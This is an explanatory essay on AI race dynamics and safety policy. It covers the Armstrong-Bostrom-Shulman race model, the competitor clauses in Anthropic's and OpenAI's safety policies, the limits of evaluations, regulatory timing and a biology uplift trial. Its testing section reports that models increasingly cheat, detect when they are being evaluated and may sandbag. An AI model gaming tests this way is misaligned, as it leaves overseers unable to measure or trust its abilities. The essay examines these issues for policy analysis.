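*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race can push well-informed teams to neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

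A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $d$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety below $s-d$, so its AI would work with a probability of at most $s-d$. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. It has no reason to overtake as long as

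$$s(1-e) \ge s-d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \le \frac{d}{e}.$$

The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting its rival to overtake:

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{e}\right).$$

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50%. If the lead also doubles to 0.4, the leader can take every precaution.

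The danger also depends on the number of teams, on what they know, and on how widely their capabilities vary. For an enmity of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Range of capabilities | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| 0 to 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0 to 2 | Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
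| 0 to 2 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is more likely when more teams compete. It is less likely when the teams' capabilities vary more widely, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. To the researchers' surprise, it is more likely when teams know more about one another's capabilities. AI companies know a good deal about one another's because they publish test scores when they launch their models.

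These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or put safety and capability on the same scale. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies release models every few months and several can earn money at once. They also treat a disaster as equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. That assumption fits an engineered pandemic much better than the faults of Bing Chat, which mainly embarrassed Microsoft. Developers have a commercial reason to test for faults that would mainly hurt them.

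*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner of a race gains a sizeable advantage, competitors deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper argues that supporters may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, a company that slows down may slow its rivals as well. OpenAI's forecasters had similarly predicted that delaying GPT-4 would slow the race.

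### Pledges that depend on competitors

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both take competition into account. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment on 24 February.

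Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. The change is therefore evidence of what the company expected from competition, but doesn't show that it had ever lost ground to a rival by pausing.

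Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons: the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company might find it impossible to put the strongest safeguards in place. It could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version of the policy on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a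 threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

They disliked the change at first but came to accept it, mainly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their best argument against it is that a pause would have been a credible warning. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but releases the model anyway won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

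Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. The other is when Anthropic has a clear lead, in which case it will delay until it either has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant. The second situation is close to the leader's choice in the race model, where a bigger lead allows more safety, though Anthropic itself judges how big its lead is.

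OpenAI adopted its clause in April 2025, the day before it released o3. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI's reason is that such a release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may then act only if:

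- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause. The clause sets stricter conditions than the critics' short quotation suggests, and outsiders could object because OpenAI would have to announce any change. But Armstrong and colleagues describe a process in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process but not stop it, because the least careful developer would determine how far the others could lower their safety. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

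### What competition explains

Competition didn't prevent every delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. It also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

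Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The post also reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by withholding Mythos. A leader that gives up its lead for safety is behaving as Armstrong and colleagues predict. OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain with their theory, because Anthropic was close behind or ahead at the time.

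Competition also explains only why companies would skip or shorten precautions that take time or money, such as longer testing of o3, which would have delayed its launch. Naming an executive responsible for risk takes little time or money, yet the median company in Stelling and colleagues' comparison scored zero for that step.

If the problem is collective action, the natural remedy is a rule that binds every developer. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to bring about such a rule than its own argument implied it should. In his November essay, Amodei asked for such rules, including a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one. A waiting period gives researchers time to study the new model, and if it applies to everyone, no company falls behind its competitors by waiting. Anthropic is trying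 a 14-day version on its own.

### Tests that can't keep up

Even a developer without competitors would have trouble finding out what its models can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, describes evaluators who once had weeks with a model and now get days. Several testers often share a single capped connection to the model, so they can't run large tests before launch. Larger tests also need more computing power, which some evaluators can no longer afford.

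Old tests stop being useful once the models do well on them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said there was "a crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95%, the score doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one, and may only mean that the developers trained them on the test.

Harder tests are expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a hacking test built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. Its head, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy the flaws on the market for exploits, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and outbid the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before testing began, and the test would lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

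Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory studies could help settle the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

In 2024 Anthropic responded to this pressure by lengthening the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize testing often over testing well. Anthropic could miss a change during the longer interval, although a large enough increase in computing power would still trigger an assessment sooner. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies instead on automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, with slower expert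 studies to check them. This approach could miss whatever the automated tests don't cover.

Models can also make a test unreliable by recognising it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and detect when they are being evaluated, which leaves testers unsure how they would behave elsewhere. OpenAI's framework suggests that if sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) prevents testers from measuring a model's real ability, they should assume a high estimate of it. This protects the public but also means applying expensive safeguards to some models that don't need them.

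Part of this problem comes from the way companies organise testing. Evaluators depend on voluntary access, so they have to stay on the companies' "good side", as Chan put it. He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. A legal right of access and public money would help with both, but they would do little about slow laboratory work and even less about models that recognise tests. Poor measurement can explain why a developer didn't know how dangerous its model was, but not why it released the model without knowing.

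### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Legislators face a related difficulty, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is visible, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models are an extreme case because nobody can recall them after release.

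Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use the term "pacing problem" for a different difficulty, which is that technology develops faster than the law. A legislature that could pass laws immediately would solve the pacing problem but still face the Collingridge dilemma, because it wouldn't know what to prohibit.

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of the difference in speed. It is the length of the programming and research tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows over $m$ months by a factor of

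$$G = 2^{m/7}.$$

| Rule | Period | Months | Growth in the time horizon at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | First draft to taking effect | 4 | 1.5 times |
| California's SB 53 | Veto of SB 1047 to taking effect | 15 | 4.4 times |
| EU AI Act | Proposal to enforcement against frontier developers | 63 | About 500 times |

A model that can work on tasks 500 times as long isn't 500 times as dangerous, and the last figure extends the trend beyond METR's data. METR also saw signs that progress had sped up in 2024, so the actual growth may have been greater. The main lesson, though, is that legislative times differ widely. China and California acted quickly by reusing existing rules or a previous bill, while much of the EU's delay was lead time that legislators chose to grant.

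The pacing problem therefore explains Europe's lag better than America's. American politicians had proposals but disagreed about whether to adopt them. California's legislature passed SB 1047 before o3 or any of the 2026 models came out, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

### The case against acting early

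Opponents of early regulation can also cite the Collingridge dilemma. If nobody knows in advance what harm a technology will do, early rules will probably address the wrong problems. For example, the original EU proposal of 2021 largely missed general-purpose models, which soon became the main concern.

Anthropic's policy offers even better support, because its authors knew the technology well and wanted the policy to work. They revised it four times in two and a half years:

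- In 2023 they treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later they decided that the level they had chosen didn't require them.
- They removed fixed testing rules, such as spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, because new research can make such methods outdated.
- In 2026 they stopped listing the controls that future models would need, and called such lists "overly rigid".

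A law that copied the 2023 version would have required companies to follow rules that the people who wrote them had abandoned.

This argument is strong against putting particular tests into a statute, but weaker against duties that don't depend on predicting the right danger, such as reporting incidents, protecting the weights or telling the public what the developer tested. Legislators can also set the goal and let an agency update the methods. Some of Anthropic's revisions to its policy loosened its own obligations, so a regulator might not have made all of them.

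#### Ball's light touch

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for mild regulation in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. The article responds to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Ball regards such a model as both a potential weapon and the next important kind of business software, so in his view a country that restricts it too tightly gives up productivity gains throughout its economy.

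Ball rejects two stronger policies. If the government took over the leading developers, they would lose private capital and might lose foreign researchers, who make up as much as half of their research staff. If it set up a licensing body like the one for medicines, that body would have to judge a very wide range of risks, and both the industry and its opponents would press it for favourable decisions. He thinks this would concentrate too much power over too general a technology.

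But Ball also thinks laissez-faire is unlikely to work. He wants a national standard for transparency about the gravest risks, more government testing for threats to national security, and a network of private organisations that check whether developers' safety claims are true. His article is about which rules to adopt, and gives little support to the view that no new rules were needed.

The best reply is that his verifiers would need a legal right of access, because a company can offer terms as narrow as those of OpenAI's embedded assessments. Transparency also doesn't stop a release, so someone would still need the power to act if an inspector found that a developer's safeguards failed. A narrow emergency power would be enough, and it wouldn't require a licence for every model.

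#### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that institutions have as little time to adapt as the pace of releases suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between developing a new ability and using it across the economy. A company can release a model in a day, but hospitals, banks and factories need years to change procedures, train staff and satisfy existing safety rules. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads at a similar pace, society will meet most of its effects gradually and can correct mistakes as it goes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks, over restricting the technology.

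They are probably right about many of the effects people fear most in everyday life, such as unsafe use in medicine, because a hospital that hasn't adopted a model can't harm patients with it. Resilience also works against open-weight models.

Their argument is much less reassuring about misuse. Criminals don't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator, so the most reckless users may adopt a new ability long before the institutions that have to defend against it. The Hugging Face breach required no adoption outside OpenAI. Slow adoption by defenders can increase the danger, because software stays vulnerable until somebody installs the fix.

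### The record of harm

The sceptics' best evidence is that, four years after ChatGPT's release, no publicly released frontier model is known to have caused mass deaths or destruction on a comparable scale. People warned in 2019 that GPT-2 would flood the internet with dangerous text, and in 2023 that models after GPT-4 might be too dangerous to train. Developers trained and released far stronger models, and the worst predictions didn't come true.

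Serious harms have occurred below that level. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. These cases count against the claim that early releases did no harm, though longer testing for biological weapons risks would not have prevented either.

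Four years is also a short time in which to observe rare events. If catastrophes occurred at a constant average rate $\lambda$ per year, the probability of seeing none in $T$ years would be $e^{-\lambda T}$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity). Setting this to 5% gives the same rule of three that applies to clean test runs:

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \text{ per year}.$$

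Four years without a catastrophe don't rule out an average of one every 16 months. They are also consistent with a rate of zero, so they don't support the pessimists either. The rate probably isn't constant, because the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 couldn't. Safeguards that sceptics consider excessive may also have prevented some harm, which would partly explain the absence of catastrophes.

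#### A biology trial with 153 novices

Experiments can provide evidence before a disaster does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

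Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This was the study's main outcome, and the difference is far too small to be statistically significant. The models of that time evidently didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, even though such models do well on written biology tests. That supports those who think written tests exaggerate the danger.

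The detailed results are less reassuring, because the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI reduced the chance of success or that it more than doubled it.

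The study was also too small to detect a moderate effect on its main question. Because so few people in either group completed the sequence, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. The participants were novices, so the result provides little evidence about what AI could do for trained biologists.

The trial's biggest limitation is that it ran in the summer of 2025, before any of the 2026 models existed. It is good evidence that the models then on sale gave novices no dramatic advantage, but weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5. A new trial would also be outdated by the time its results came out, as Anthropic found when it supported a large laboratory study.

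### Acting before the evidence is complete

Supporters and opponents of early rules both have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for proof, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Their first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, pointed to two ways to ease it. A rule can be written to take effect only when specified evidence of danger appears, or it can require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

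The conditional approach addresses much of the sceptics' case, because it requires little if the danger never appears. It also addresses the worry about slow legislation, since legislators would decide how to respond before they needed to. But Anthropic's policy was a conditional rule, and it became hard to apply when models came close to a threshold and the tests couldn't show whether they had crossed it.

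A conditional law would therefore have to specify what happens when the result is unclear. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards then, even though its evidence wasn't good enough to persuade others to do the same. If the law made that the default, a developer that wanted to avoid the cost of those safeguards would have to produce better evidence, which would give it a reason to pay for the longer tests that evaluators say they can't afford.
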